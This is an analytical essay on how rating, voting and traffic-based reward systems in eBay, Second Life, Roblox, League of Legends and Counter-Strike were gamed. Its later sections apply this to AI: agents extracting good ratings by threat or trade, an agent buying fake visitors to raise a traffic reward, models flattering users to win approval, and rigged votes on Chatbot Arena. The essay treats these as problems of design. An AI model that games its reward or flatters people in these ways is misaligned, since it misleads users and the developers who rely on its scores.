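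People have a reason to protect a good reputation if they expect to need it again. But Koster warns that in a large population where they rarely meet the same person twice, they may collect good ratings to exploit in one big betrayal. *Reputation*, by Dingledine, Freedman and colleagues, describes a group that did this on eBay in 2000. Its members traded honestly until their ratings were good enough for expensive auctions, then took the buyers' money and disappeared. Ricdic's position at EBANK had given him a similar opportunity.

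A crude scoring formula can hide cheating. If a score is the number of good ratings minus bad ones, a seller who cheats 50 of 200 customers still scores 100, while a completely honest seller with ten customers scores 10. Dingledine and colleagues point out that eBay's written comments help because a few angry customers can ruin a seller whatever the score.

Cabral and Hortaçsu found that sellers received more negative ratings than usual just before they left eBay. Some may have been using their good reputations to cheat buyers, but others may have been failing as businesses, so we can't tell from this pattern how common planned cheating was.

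### Ratings that are harder to abuse

A company can restrict ratings to people who have completed a transaction together. If The Sims Online had done this, the Sims Mafia could not have marked a stranger red on arrival. On eBay, people could still fake sales to their friends, but they had to pay the site a commission each time. Requiring proof that goods had changed hands would have made fake sales more expensive.

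This checks that something happened between two accounts, but it doesn't stop the person who received a bad rating from starting again. Ultima Online's murder counts were tied to real killings and failed anyway. The company also has to choose an event that is hard to fake. Koster thought players could easily fake time spent together, and could run up a count of monsters killed by choosing weak ones. He therefore thought shared experience points would be the best evidence that a group had played together. Some of the behaviour people most want to rate, such as an obnoxious remark in chat, involves no transaction.

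Another approach is to show each viewer only the ratings from people they trust, or from people those people trust. A thousand fake accounts that praise one another then have no effect unless someone in the viewer's network vouches for one of them. Advogato, an online community, used a system of this type. It started from a few trusted members and followed their recommendations outwards, so the trust that reached a cheat's fake accounts couldn't exceed the trust that honest members had given the cheat.

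This would have hidden the Sims Mafia's red links from most players. But newcomers, who most need advice about whom to trust, have no network and so see no ratings. A commenter suggested that the company could start them off with a list of members it considers good. That would help newcomers judge others, but not help others judge them. The Star Wars Galaxies team discussed copying Advogato and decided that word of mouth worked best.

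Word of mouth works in small groups that keep meeting. Koster puts the limit at about 150 people. He thinks games with levels benefit from word of mouth because players who advance at the same speed keep running into each other. A reader of Schneier's post gave an example from A Tale in the Desert, a game without direct violence. Some new players formed a guild to harass and extort others, and experienced players in wealthy guilds joined forces against them. Players struggle to progress in that game if nobody established will trade with them, and the extortionists eventually left. Players who know each other this well hardly need a score, but they can't all know each other in a game with a hundred thousand players.

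### Asking for opinions instead of accepting them

A commenter on Koster's essay described the most promising idea, a system that the text-based role-playing game AmberMUSH used to decide which characters should advance. Anyone could nominate a character, but extra nominations made almost no difference. Once a month, an administrator picked five players at random for a secret panel. The panel discussed a list of about five names and voted on each in secret. Votes against a character did no harm. If many panellists abstained because they didn't know the character, another panel would consider it later. Panellists never voted on their own alternate accounts.

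The commenter says that this worked very well and was extremely resistant to vote farming, because the staff asked for opinions and ignored unsolicited ones. This is only one person's account, but the arithmetic supports it. Suppose a cheat controls 20 of a game's 1,000 accounts. If anyone can vote and most players don't bother, 20 votes may easily win. If a random panel of five decides by majority, the cheat has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of controlling at least three seats. With 200 accounts, the chance rises to about 6 percent, so the company still has to limit alternate accounts.

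Choosing voters at random also weakens extortion. A gang can't credibly threaten a bad vote if its members don't know whether they will be asked to vote, and it can't show the victim three bad votes in advance.

The commenter doubted that the system would suit a large game, because a random panel wouldn't know the person it was judging. A company could solve this by asking people who have just played together. After a group's hour-long quest, for example, it could privately ask each member about one of the others. It could also show a panel of strangers a record of what happened, and mix in test cases to check their judgement.

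### Agents that rate each other

If an AI agent both gives and receives ratings, and its owner tells it to keep its own rating as high as possible, it can offer good ratings in return for good ones or threaten to give bad ones. It can do this without exploiting a bug, and a training process that rewards only the score will reward a rating won by a threat as much as one won by good work.

eBay users also had this problem when buyers and sellers rated each other. Friedman and Resnick report that users held back criticism for fear of getting the same in return. After one sale went wrong by accident, the seller sent the buyer a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked them not to leave a negative comment. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative or neutral ratings (Hilden, 2008, *EBay's Decision to Take Away Sellers' Ability to Rate Buyers*). This kept sellers from using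 ratings to retaliate, but it also removed a way for them to warn one another about bad buyers.

The equivalent for an agent that serves people is to let them rate the agent but not let the agent rate them. Agents that trade with one another may need ratings in both directions. The company can then hide each rating until both sides have submitted theirs, and refuse later changes so that nobody can sell the removal of a bad rating.

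The ease of getting a new name is an even bigger problem with agents, because an owner can start a hundred copies as easily as one. Making newcomers wait before they are trusted won't deter owners much. Ultima Online's killers had already automated the waiting, and a week of unpopularity won't discourage an agent. Limiting the value of a new agent's deals would cost its owner more. The company should also attach bad ratings to the owner, so that any new copy inherits them.

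Good ratings can also mislead, because an owner can replace the model behind an agent's name overnight. The score would then describe a program that is no longer running. The company could reset the agent's good ratings after such a change but keep the owner's bad ones.

Some agents will also know when their work ends. Friedman and Resnick assumed that people don't know in advance when they will leave, because someone who does can cheat at the last moment without consequences. An agent set up to trade for one week is in that position on the seventh day, when it has no further use for a good rating. The company could hold a deposit from the owner until customers have had time to complain, so that the owner still has money at stake after the agent stops.

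## Second Life and Roblox: paying creators for popularity

Linden Lab, the company behind Second Life, paid users directly for being popular, whereas a good rating on eBay earned a seller money only if buyers noticed it. The company opened this virtual world to the public in 2003 and left nearly all the building to its users, called residents. They bought land, put up clubs, shops and gardens, and traded in Linden dollars (L$), which sold for about 270 to the US dollar in early 2006. Linden Lab wanted places worth visiting, so it tried paying residents based on votes, ratings and how long visitors stayed.

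### Ratings that paid a weekly bonus

Residents rated one another on behaviour, appearance and building, and good ratings raised the weekly bonus that Linden Lab added to their basic income. *Bonus stipend payments to be stabilized for better predictability*, by the company's founder, Philip Linden (2003), gave the previous formula as three quarters of a resident's total rating plus a quarter of the week's change. Everyone who qualified shared a fixed pool. Bonuses had been shrinking, and many residents needed them to pay the game's taxes on land and objects. From 20 August 2003, the company let the pool grow with the number of residents and counted only total ratings.

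Residents paid a small one-time fee to rate someone, and each rating raised the recipient's weekly bonus. Residents therefore held ratings parties, where everyone rated everyone else. If 30 people attended and a rating cost L$1, each guest spent L$29 and left with 29 new ratings. The bonuses came from a shared pool, so residents who stayed away lost some of their income to the guests.

The July instalment of Engadget's Second Life column, *Peering Inside* (2008), reports that some volunteer mentors refused to help newcomers who hadn't first given them a good rating. Gangs also held raids in which they all marked down a chosen victim, as the Sims Mafia had. Other residents could learn very little from the ratings. *Rating system proposal* (Nekokami Dragonfly, 2005) mentions complaints about people who had ratings for building but had never made even a plywood box. It proposed letting residents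 rate a builder only by clicking on something that person had built. Another resident replied that no checklist would work and that staff should hand out bonuses themselves.

In January 2005, Linden Lab halved the rating bonuses and stopped paying for events that weren't educational (Linden Lab, 2005). These cuts reduced the supply of new currency by about L$4.5 million a month. The company gave inflation as its reason and didn't mention ratings parties.

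According to a resident in the forum thread *Why the "camping"?* (Dao Tiger, 2006), it also raised the fee for giving a rating from L$1 to L$25 and ended the bonuses months later. A higher fee makes a rating take longer to pay for itself. If a rating added L$0.50 a week to the bonus (an invented figure), it would recover a L$1 fee in two weeks and a L$25 fee in 50 weeks. At that rate, anyone who planned to stay for more than a year could still profit from a party.

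Residents kept spending money to improve their ratings after the bonuses ended, although by early 2006 few people who understood the system looked at anyone's ratings but their own. By July 2008 Linden Lab had removed the ratings, saying this was to reduce the load on its database. Engadget suspected that the system's failure was also a reason. By then few people relied on the ratings to judge others, so removing them did little harm.

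### From votes to visitors' time

Linden Lab had also tried asking residents which places they liked. It put up green pillars called voting stations, where residents could click to vote for the plot of land. Each resident had one vote per plot per day, and every night the company paid landowners according to the votes their plots received. According to the company, quoted in the May instalment of Engadget's *Peering Inside* (2008), groups of friends flew around voting for each other's land. Some built vote farms, rows of tiny plots each with a different owner and a voting station, so that they could vote for everyone without travelling far.

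In March 2003, Linden Lab reduced the payments and began drawing them from a fixed nightly pool (Linden Lab, 2003). The pool capped what farmed votes could cost the company, but every farmed vote now took money from another landowner.

The company then replaced the votes with a score it called dwell, later renamed traffic. The score was designed to give each resident one vote per day, divided among the places they visited in proportion to the time they spent at each. Visits shorter than five minutes didn't count. Someone who spent three hours at a club, two in a garden and one in a shop would give the club half a vote, the garden a third and the shop a sixth.

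This stopped people from voting for fifty friends a day, but it gave the most weight to visitors who went nowhere else. A resident who visited six places split one vote among them, while an alternate account that never left its owner's shop gave that shop a whole vote. The dwell score still resisted large-scale cheating for a while, according to Engadget. But Linden Lab rewarded high scores with a higher position in search results, regular payments in Linden dollars, and bonuses for the most popular sites. Second Life Wiki's *About Traffic* reports that in August 2004 the company shared US$2,308 among 36 landowners, an average of $64 each.

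According to the wiki, from 2006 a plot earned one point for each minute an avatar spent there. Residents argued about this for years, and in 2008 the company told Engadget that each avatar had one point to share out per day, which the column showed to be impossible. If the wiki is right, one avatar left standing in a shop all day earned it 1,440 points, as many as 288 customers who each stayed for five minutes.

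### What a camping chair cost

Landowners found they could pay people to stay. They set out camping chairs, which paid a small sum at regular intervals to any avatar sitting on them. Some versions had the avatar dance or wash windows instead. The person behind the avatar could do something else in the meantime, so the crowd in a popular club often consisted of avatars whose users were away.

In the forum discussion, one resident reported a rate of L$3 every ten minutes. Another had photographed a dancer who had earned L$843 in 2,818 minutes, almost exactly the same rate. At that rate, an avatar that stayed for 24 hours cost the landowner L$432.

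In *LL to Dump Developers Incentives* (2005), Anshe Chung, a prominent land dealer, complained that 12,000 points were no longer enough to compete. Chung had once had three or four locations on the list of popular places and now had none. A club owner in the same discussion thought that 48,000 points would be enough for the list, and said that the top place had more than 100,000. At one point a minute per avatar, a place with 12,000 points would have needed 25 more avatars around the clock to reach 48,000.

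| How the owner gets 25 avatars | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| Camping chairs at the early 2006 rate | L$10,800, or about US$40 |
| Camping chairs at a rate seen in May 2009 | About US$1.64 |
| The owner's own bots | Only the cost of running them |

The 2009 rate comes from *Linden Lab expands Second Life traffic gaming policy*, in which Nino (2009) reports finding an avatar that had earned the equivalent of 3 US cents in more than 11 hours.

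At the 2006 rate, a shop that made L$100 on each sale needed 108 extra sales a day to cover the chairs, unless the campers spent some of their wages there. Even a single chair, if it was always occupied, cost L$3,024 a week. That was more than a prominent advertisement at a couple of thousand Linden dollars a week, though one resident had guessed that camping would be cheaper. One landlord who had tried camping was spending L$10 for every L$1 it brought in from the company's traffic payments. For an owner like that, camping made sense only if the higher rank attracted enough real customers.

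The sitters treated it as a business too. One ran five accounts, each earning L$3 every ten minutes, for a total of L$2,160 a day, or about US$8. The extra accounts had cost US$40 in total, so he or she would have recovered that money in five days.

Owners later found a way to avoid paying. They advertised chairs that paid well, filled them with their own bots, and had the bots return the money. Real campers came and waited for a free seat, and the time they spent waiting also raised the score. The April instalment of Engadget's *Peering Inside* (2008) estimates that this brought in perhaps 50 percent more traffic than ordinary camping.

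Crowds stopped being a useful guide for shoppers. One shopper had always gone to the busiest places because nine times out of ten they had something worthwhile, but began looking at quieter ones instead. The idle crowds also slowed the servers for everyone. A resident who was paying for half a region to display an Egyptian temple earned a little from traffic and resented how much of the money went to people who had only put down chairs.

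Not everybody saw this as cheating. Yumi Murakami, another resident, argued that people sat in the chairs because they wanted free money, so the chairs gave visitors what they wanted. That was true of the sitters, but the score was supposed to help other people find places they would enjoy, and a visit made only for money is poor evidence that a place is enjoyable.

### Ending the payments but keeping the rank

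Linden Lab first responded by announcing, in December 2005, that it would phase out the US dollar bonuses, called Developer Incentives, by the end of March 2006. Robin Linden, a staff member, told residents that all traffic payments were "an indirect and sometimes inaccurate way" to acknowledge a contribution.

People who ran small, honest venues expected to suffer most from the end of the bonuses. Travis Lambert, who ran a centre for new residents, said in *LL to Dump Developers Incentives* that the bonuses covered 90 to 100 percent of smaller venues' budgets but only a small part of what large ones spent. FurNation Worlds, a community with four regions and often 60 to 70 people online, used no camping chairs and had come second in the latest round of bonuses. Its builder objected to losing money that the community had earned in the way the company intended. Lambert predicted that the camping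 chairs would survive, because the daily payments in Linden dollars were continuing.

Philip Linden (2006) ended those payments as well in April 2006. They had totalled L$4.7 million in March, worth about US$16,000. The stated reason was again the currency, which had lost about 11 percent of its value since mid-February. He did not mention camping in the announcement.

The chairs stayed in use after the payments ended, because a high traffic score still moved a shop up the search results. In April 2008 an Engadget column estimated that about 10,000 bots and campers were online at any time. Its evidence was that when Second Life broke down, real users logged off in frustration, but the number online never fell below 10,000 to 11,000. The column assumed that only about 500 of those were people determined to wait.

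Some large companies bought fake crowds. Nino names the Italian energy firm Enel and the German internet provider T-Online, whose sites had once offered little besides camping. A marketing department that has to show its employer a busy site has a reason to buy visitors even if none become customers.

### The 2009 rules against fake visitors

On 23 April 2009 Linden Lab announced that it would treat using bots to raise traffic as a violation, starting a week later. The company kept the traffic score because it considered the score useful information about land. Bots were still allowed for other purposes, and operators would be able to register theirs so that they no longer counted towards traffic. In May the company extended the ban to camping chairs and anything else meant to inflate the score.

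Linden Lab aimed the penalties at the people who benefited from the bots. Nino (2009), in *Linden Lab to take action against Second Life SEO bots*, explains that a banned bot account takes a few minutes to replace and its operator is often hard to identify. A landowner with a shop and regular customers is easy to identify and has more to lose. Nino also warns that anyone could send bots to a rival's land to get the rival punished.

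Linden Lab could avoid that problem by subtracting the fake visitors' minutes from the score before punishing anybody. Sending bots would then not help a rival or raise the owner's own rank. The company could reserve penalties for cases where it can show that the landowner arranged the visits, for instance through payments from a camping chair.

At first the rules had little effect. Engadget's *Linden Lab's new traffic bot policy, one week on* (2009) reported that 23 sites known for traffic bots had as many bots after 12 days as before. In June, Engadget's *Second Life traffic gaming* (2009) reported 53 avatars camping in one shop and included an interview with someone who ran 70 camping bots. The operator claimed to make US$100 to $200 a week for a few minutes' work and said the new policy had helped because nervous competitors had left. At the rate Nino had seen a few days earlier, 70 bots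 would have earned about $32 a week, so the operator had either found chairs that paid much more or was exaggerating.

The company enforced its rule against a leading fashion designer while the rows of bots stayed in place. The designer received a warning for a Lucky Chair, which gives a prize to a visitor whose name begins with the letter it is showing. These chairs attracted people who raised the traffic score, but the prizes were usually items that shop owners had made specially, and groups of residents enjoyed hunting for them.

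The evidence for a later improvement is mixed. In September, Engadget's *Second Life median concurrency declines as bots/campers progressively purged* (2009) reported that the median number of users online had fallen after years of growth, and attributed this to the removal of more than 15,000 bots. But the number online at the quietest times had stayed at around 40,000. Bots stay online day and night, so removing 15,000 of them should have lowered that figure too, unless more real people had started logging in at quiet times. The article had no firm explanation. Engadget's history of the year, *The Virtual Whirl* (2010), called progress so slight and erratic that it wasn't clear whether anyone at the company was working on the problem.

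Camping survived on a small scale where it could not affect the rankings. In a later forum discussion, *camping these days*, a resident describes putting eight chairs on land that didn't appear in search, simply to be generous to visitors.

### Roblox and Fortnite pay for players who spend

Roblox, a platform where people play games made by other users, pays creators in Robux, a currency they can exchange for real money. Part of that pay used to depend on how long Premium subscribers spent in each game. This gave creators a reason to keep people logged in, whether or not they were playing, and many Roblox games have areas where a character can stand idle and collect rewards.

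In July 2025 Roblox replaced that scheme with Creator Rewards. A creator earns 5 Robux when a player who has recently spent money stays in the creator's game for at least ten minutes, if it is one of the first three games where the player does so that day. At launch, players qualified if they had spent at least $9.99 in the previous 60 days. Creators also receive 35 percent of the first $100 spent by new or returning players they bring to Roblox.

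The spending requirement makes fake visitors expensive, and a bot that sits in a game without spending money now earns the creator nothing. Since September 2025 Roblox has paid creators about 0.38 US cents per Robux, so a qualifying visit is worth 1.9 cents. A bot that visited three games by the same creator every day for 60 days would earn that creator $3.42 and cost $9.99 to qualify. The creator could recover some of the cost by having the bot buy items in those games, and someone using stolen cards would pay nothing, so Roblox still has to look for fraud.

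The new formula creates other bad incentives. The daily reward stops growing after the first ten minutes of a visit, so a creator gains more from bringing the same players back the next day than from keeping them playing for an hour. Daily gifts and streaks are good at bringing players back, even to a dull game. Even a game that children love earns little from either reward if they have no money to spend.

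Roblox also displays how many likes each game has received, and creators often promise everyone a free item once the total reaches a target. Real players give these likes, but they may do so more because they want the item than because they like the game.

Epic Games, which makes the shooting game Fortnite, sets aside 40 percent of its net revenue from most Fortnite purchases for the makers of the game's maps, including its own teams. It divides this money according to how much people play each map and how well the map attracts and keeps players. Some maps became popular because a character could gain experience points there while its player was away, and Epic limits how many points a map can give. As with Linden Lab's nightly pool, idle time on one map can reduce what other creators earn. In September 2025 Epic announced that creators would also be able to sell items inside their maps. After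 store fees, they would receive everything players spent until the end of 2026, and half from then on.

### What each measure encouraged

Second Life's residents expected any replacement for traffic to have its own weaknesses. When they heard a rumour in 2006 that the company might rank shops by sales, one pointed out that owners would buy their own products through alternate accounts. Another joked that a sales score would get rid of people who built a nice place just for others to visit.

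| What the company counts | The easy way to raise it |
|---|---|
| Votes for a place | Vote for friends, or build a vote farm |
| A share of each visitor's day | Use accounts that never go anywhere else |
| Minutes spent | Pay people to sit, or run bots |
| Sales | Buy from oneself |
| Return visits | Offer daily gifts, or have bots log in every day |
| Ten-minute visits by paying players | Attract people who spend, and give them a reason to return |

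Sales and visits by paying players are more expensive to fake than the other measures, because the company can take a share of every purchase, as eBay did. If it keeps 30 percent, an owner who spends $100 in their own shop loses $30, so faking sales is worthwhile only if the higher rank brings in more than $30 of extra profit. Second Life owners could use bots to add minutes without paying such a fee. But these measures leave out anything people enjoy without paying, such as the Egyptian temple.

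Removing a score stops people from inflating it, and this worked for Second Life's ratings because hardly anyone used them. But search results have to appear in some order. If a company stops using traffic to rank them, it needs another measure, and owners will start trying to inflate that instead.

The landowners stopped buying visitors when the chairs cost more than the extra customers brought in. An AI agent rewarded only for traffic would probably keep buying visitors until its budget ran out.

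The developer could subtract the agent's spending from its reward, which would give the agent the same reason to stop as a landowner had. This would have worked reasonably well at 2006 prices. But by 2009, 36,000 points a day cost less than two US dollars, and an agent that could run its own bots would pay even less. The developer would also have to exclude visitors the agent had paid or created, which requires records the agent can't edit of where its money goes and which accounts it controls.

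Excluding fake visitors would not stop the agent from attracting real ones with gifts. Language models trained on users' approval can similarly raise their scores by telling people what they want to hear. A search for bots would not detect this, because the approval is sincere and comes from real people.

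## League of Legends and Counter-Strike: players who judge other players

Voting and visiting in Second Life took no thought. Riot Games and Valve, which run two of the most popular competitive games, asked experienced players for more careful judgments, showing them evidence of another player's conduct and having them decide whether that player deserved punishment.

In Riot's League of Legends, two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. Teammates are often strangers and a match commonly lasts half an hour, so one abusive player can spoil that time for four others. *Governance in League of Legends* (Kou and Nardi, 2014) reports that Riot received thousands of complaints almost every day. But a complaint takes only a few clicks, and someone who has just lost may complain about a teammate who merely played badly.

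### The Tribunal

Riot opened the Tribunal in 2011 to review these complaints. It gathered the reports against a frequently reported player into a case file, with information about the matches they came from. Other players read the file and voted to punish or pardon the player. PC Gamer's *Using League of Legends new peer review system to judge griefers* explains that voters had to have reached level 30 and could not have been banned. Reaching that level took many hours, which made it time-consuming to create many alternate accounts to vote with.

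At first, Riot paid voters a little in-game currency when their verdict matched the majority's, but it later stopped. One player who counted the results found that fewer than 10 percent of cases ended in a pardon, according to KitGuru's *Less than 10 per cent of LoL tribunal cases end in pardon*. Someone who voted to punish every time, without reading the cases, would have earned the payment in more than nine cases out of ten. Someone who read a case carefully and judged the player innocent might have gone unpaid, because the majority could still have voted to punish.

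The low pardon rate doesn't prove that voters were careless, because players reached the Tribunal only after many reports. Riot compared verdicts with its own staff's decisions and reported that they agreed in nearly 80 percent of cases. Random verdicts could produce that much agreement. If staff and voters had each punished 90 percent of cases at random, they would both have punished 81 percent and both pardoned 1 percent, agreeing on 82 percent. It would be more useful to know how often voters pardoned the players staff considered innocent.

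Riot took the Tribunal offline in 2014. It was slow and dealt with only a small part of the problem. Jeffrey Lin, who led Riot's work on player behaviour, found that 87 percent of bad behaviour came from people who usually behaved acceptably and were having a bad day, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Homophobia, sexism, racism reduced to 2 percent of League of Legends matches*. The Tribunal judged the most frequently reported players, so it missed most of these people, and its verdicts came too late to correct behaviour well. Riot replaced it with software trained on players' judgements of which behaviour was unacceptable. From 2015, the software could send a penalty, with the offending chat attached, within about 15 minutes of a match.

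That July, Lin reported that homophobia, sexism and racism together appeared in 2 percent of matches. MCV's *Incidences of homophobia, sexism and racism in League of Legends have fallen* also reports that verbal abuse had dropped by more than 40 percent and that 91.6 percent of offenders never offended again after one penalty. SiliconANGLE's *How League of Legends fights player abuse with machine learning* (2015) applies the 2 percent figure to abusive behaviour in general, which is a much broader claim.

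The 91.6 percent also does not show how much the penalties achieved. If most offenders were having a bad day, many would have behaved better afterwards without a penalty. Some may have left the game or moved to another account. To measure the effect of the penalties, Riot would have to compare these players with similar offenders it had not punished.

### Commendations in League of Legends

In 2012 Riot introduced Honor, which let players commend others after a match for qualities such as being helpful or friendly. Riot soon reported that complaints of verbal abuse had fallen by 41 percent in ordinary matches and by 17 percent in ranked ones, where players compete for a place on a ladder.

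However, complaints are only an indirect measure of abuse. Honor gave players something else to click on after a match, so some may have complained less even if they experienced no less abuse. Complaints fell less in ranked matches, which suggests that commendations restrain players less when they care more about winning.

Friends can agree to commend each other, and players also offered such trades to strangers. There is little public evidence of how common this was, but the rules made it slow. A 2017 redesign gave each player one commendation per match, which had to go to a teammate. Five friends who each wanted 29 commendations would then have had to play 29 matches together, which takes more than 14 hours at half an hour per match, while a Second Life resident could collect 29 ratings at a single party.

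### Overwatch and its test cases

Valve had a harder question for its players. In Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, a team shooting game, some people ran programs that aimed for them or showed them opponents through walls. An honest expert can look much the same to the person who has just been shot. In 2013 Valve began testing Overwatch (no relation to Blizzard's game of that name), in which players reviewed recordings of suspects. It worked in four steps:

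1. Valve chose investigators by their wins, account age, hours played, skill and the number of reports against them.
2. An investigator received a recording of a suspect, without the suspect's name. The Escapist reports that Valve picked eight rounds of the match at random.
3. The investigator watched for about ten minutes and either found an offence or answered "Insufficient Evidence".
4. Valve combined several investigators' verdicts and banned the suspect only if they agreed. The length of the ban depended on the offence and on any earlier convictions.

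Investigators who accurately judged more cases gained more influence over later verdicts, according to Savage's *CS:GO community to regulate itself through "Overwatch"*.

Valve checked accuracy by including cases to which it already knew the answer, some of them recordings of professionals, whose play is good enough to look suspicious. PCGamesN's *Counter-Strike* reports that the investigators dismissed every test case correctly. They also found disruptive behaviour in 90 percent of cases against heavily reported players. Valve didn't say how many tests it had run. If it ran 100, investigators who wrongly convicted 3 percent of innocent players would have had about a one in twenty chance of a perfect record.

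### Three reliable reviewers against five careless ones

Suppose eight people review a recording. Three are reliable and reach the right verdict 95 percent of the time, whether the suspect is guilty or innocent. The other five are careless and reach it only 60 percent of the time. If the three reliable reviewers vote guilty and the five careless ones vote innocent, a simple majority would clear the suspect.

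A reliable reviewer votes guilty for 95 percent of cheats and 5 percent of innocent players. A guilty vote from that person therefore multiplies the odds of guilt by 95/5, or 19. An innocent vote from a careless reviewer divides them by only 60/40, or 1.5. If the odds start out even, the calculation is

19 × 19 × 19 ÷ (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5) ≈ 903.

The odds are now about 903 to 1 that the suspect cheated, a probability of 99.9 percent. Edgegap's *Anti Cheat Deep Dive* says that Valve combined votes with this type of statistical model and required about 99.8 percent confidence, so these votes would be enough to convict. If everyone had voted the other way, a majority vote would have convicted someone who had only a 0.1 percent chance of being guilty.

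The result also depends on what share of suspects in the queue are guilty. If only one in five is guilty, the same eight votes give a 99.6 percent probability of guilt, and the suspect goes free. If nine in ten are guilty, the probability is 99.99 percent.

If a suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent before the review, three reliable reviewers who all vote guilty are enough to convict. It would take 16 careless reviewers to meet the same standard, and they would have to judge independently. If one person controls all 16 accounts, or all 16 reviewers believe that anyone so good must be cheating, their votes together provide little more evidence than one vote.

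### Valve's cheat classifier

By 2018, people were playing about 600,000 ten-player Counter-Strike matches a day. At ten minutes per player, reviewing every player once would have taken a million hours each day. Valve therefore trained a program called VACnet on past Overwatch verdicts to pick out suspects. Valve's John McDonald explained the system in a talk that year, which PC Gamer reported in *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters*.

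VACnet examined 140 of a player's shots, including how their aim moved from half a second before each shot to a quarter of a second after. It then estimated how likely human reviewers were to convict. Valve did not ban people on this estimate alone. It sent the likely cheats to Overwatch, where investigators convicted 80 to 95 percent of them, compared with 15 to 30 percent of the suspects whom players had reported. (The 90 percent from the 2013 test covered only heavily reported players.)

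The better selection saved investigators a lot of time. If six investigators each spend ten minutes on a case, it takes an hour of their combined time. Each conviction then takes five hours at a conviction rate of 20 percent, but only about 67 minutes at 90 percent. Valve needed about 1,700 processors for the daily work and bought twice that number, which PC Gamer estimated cost a few million dollars or more.

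A high conviction rate means that VACnet's accusations held up, but it doesn't measure how many cheats VACnet missed. McDonald admitted that subtle cheating was still hard to catch. According to the summary of McDonald's talk (2018), certain types of cheat fell a hundredfold, so VACnet probably worked best against blatant ones.

The conviction rate could approach 100 percent after Valve retrained VACnet, then fall as cheaters changed their methods. Human investigators could still recognise a new method, and their verdicts became the next training data. Retraining takes about six hours, according to Edgegap. Reward models also need fresh human judgements, because a model in training may produce answers that the reward model was not trained on and scores too highly.

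### A reviewer who always votes guilty

Better case selection gave Overwatch's rewards the same weakness as the Tribunal's. Rock Paper Shotgun's *CSGO Overwatch guide* explains that investigators received experience points for accurate verdicts, and Valve judged accuracy largely by agreement with the majority. Once VACnet supplied most of the cases, an investigator who always voted guilty could expect to be right most of the time.

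A teenager's home-made AI, HestiaNet, shows how hard such records are to interpret. It reviewed 14,782 cases over two years, and 14,515 of them ended in a ban, a success rate of 98 percent. A program that convicted everyone would have had the same rate on those cases. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Teenager identifies over 14,000 CS:GO cheaters with homebrewed AI* questioned the rate and suggested that Valve's own software might deserve some of the credit.

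Accuracy weighting makes this worse if the company measures accuracy as a single number. In a queue where 90 percent of suspects are guilty, a reviewer who always convicts is right 90 percent of the time, and the calculation would multiply the odds of guilt by nine for each of their votes. The correct multiplier is one, because this reviewer is as likely to convict an innocent player as a guilty one. The company can detect such reviewers only if the queue includes enough players it knows to be innocent, such as Valve's professionals. It also needs some known cheats in the queue to detect reviewers who acquit everybody.

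### From jurors to labellers

Valve replaced Global Offensive with Counter-Strike 2 in 2023 and did not bring back the public version of Overwatch. In April 2024 it let "trusted partners" review recordings, according to csdb.gg's *How Bad Is the CS2 Cheating Problem?*, which traces the changes through Valve's release notes. *Valve Returns Overwatch to CS2* (Понікарчик, 2026) reports that Valve invited a small number of ordinary players to try a new version in August 2026.

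These reviewers' verdicts only train VACnet and don't convict anyone. PC Guru's *Még mindig nem CS:GO a CS2, de már az Overwatchot visszakaptuk* (2026) describes how the system shows them suspicious moments instead of eight whole rounds and asks about aiming help, seeing through walls, scripted jumps and bot-like behaviour. In 2018, reviewers decided whether to convict suspects chosen by software. They now label examples, and software can stop a match in progress.

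This protects honest players sooner. It also removes the reason to lie about a particular suspect, since the verdict can't directly save or harm that person. But a group that repeatedly gave false labels could affect many later decisions, so Valve needs test cases as much as before.

When the software flags a player, it disconnects them and anyone who joined the match with them, and bars them all from every mode for at least a day. Steam Support's *CS2* page says that staff cannot lift these penalties, but that Valve's servers automatically reverse any that Valve finds to be mistaken. Valve reversed two batches of wrongful bans, in December 2025 and January 2026. Automatic reversal helps when one fault affects many people at once, but it is much less useful to an innocent person with an unusual style of play, who has no way to present their side. Appeals would give Valve a sample of its mistakes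 to learn from, but cheaters would appeal too, and someone would have to read every appeal.

Valve publishes no figures for bans or mistakes in Counter-Strike 2, so outsiders can't tell whether the new arrangement works better than the old one.

### False reports and shared prejudices

Player reports are still the easiest part of these systems to abuse. Rubio reports in *CS:GO hackers cheat Overwatch system to circumvent bans* that cheaters interfered with verdicts and filed mass false reports against honest players, including some well-known ones. According to Steam Support, Valve's general rule is that reports alone never lead to a permanent anti-cheat ban. Too many reports can lead to shorter penalties for spoiling a match, and Valve says it has safeguards against abuse but does not describe them.

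False reports do less damage when reports are used only to choose which cases to examine. A thousand false reports then waste reviewers' time, but people with no connection to the accusers still have to be convinced by the recording. Assigning reviewers at random also helps, as it did for AmberMUSH's secret panels.

None of this removes a prejudice that most reviewers share. Better evidence helps reviewers judge whether someone used an aiming program, because that question has a factual answer, but whether a joke in chat deserves punishment depends on whom the company asks. The Tribunal's reviewers were players who had reached level 30, which excluded anyone who had already quit because of abuse. Those who remained may have been unusually tolerant of it.

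### Raters and rankings for AI models

AI developers also have to decide whose judgement to use. Users give quick thumbs-up ratings for free, but such ratings contributed to the flattery in OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update. Paid raters can take more care. For an earlier model, InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well in a screening test. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the contractors agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons.

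Some of that disagreement is legitimate, since two people can reasonably prefer different answers. Paying raters for matching the majority encourages them to guess what others will choose, as the Tribunal's payments did. A rater who checks the facts and finds that the more confident answer is wrong may lose money for saying so.

A better test would copy Valve's use of professionals, who looked guilty but were known to be innocent. The developer could pair a polished answer that contains an error with a plain, correct one, and give less weight to raters who keep choosing the polished one. This works only for questions with a correct answer. For matters of taste, the developer can check that raters are attentive and consistent, but it still has to decide whose taste to follow.

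Public rankings have less control over who votes. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two randomly chosen models and picks the better one. The site hides the models' names until after the vote. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested these protections in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* by simulating attacks on a record of about 1.7 million past votes. Any one model appeared in only about 1 percent of new comparisons, so waiting to vote for a favourite was slow. But the ranking depends on all the results together, so votes on other models could also move the favourite up. A few hundred rigged votes were enough to improve its position.

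Overwatch's protections would only partly help the Arena. Visitors write their own questions, which makes it easier to recognise a model from its answer, and most questions have no agreed best answer to test voters against. The site could still compare each visitor's votes with the usual pattern and limit the weight of any new voter's votes.

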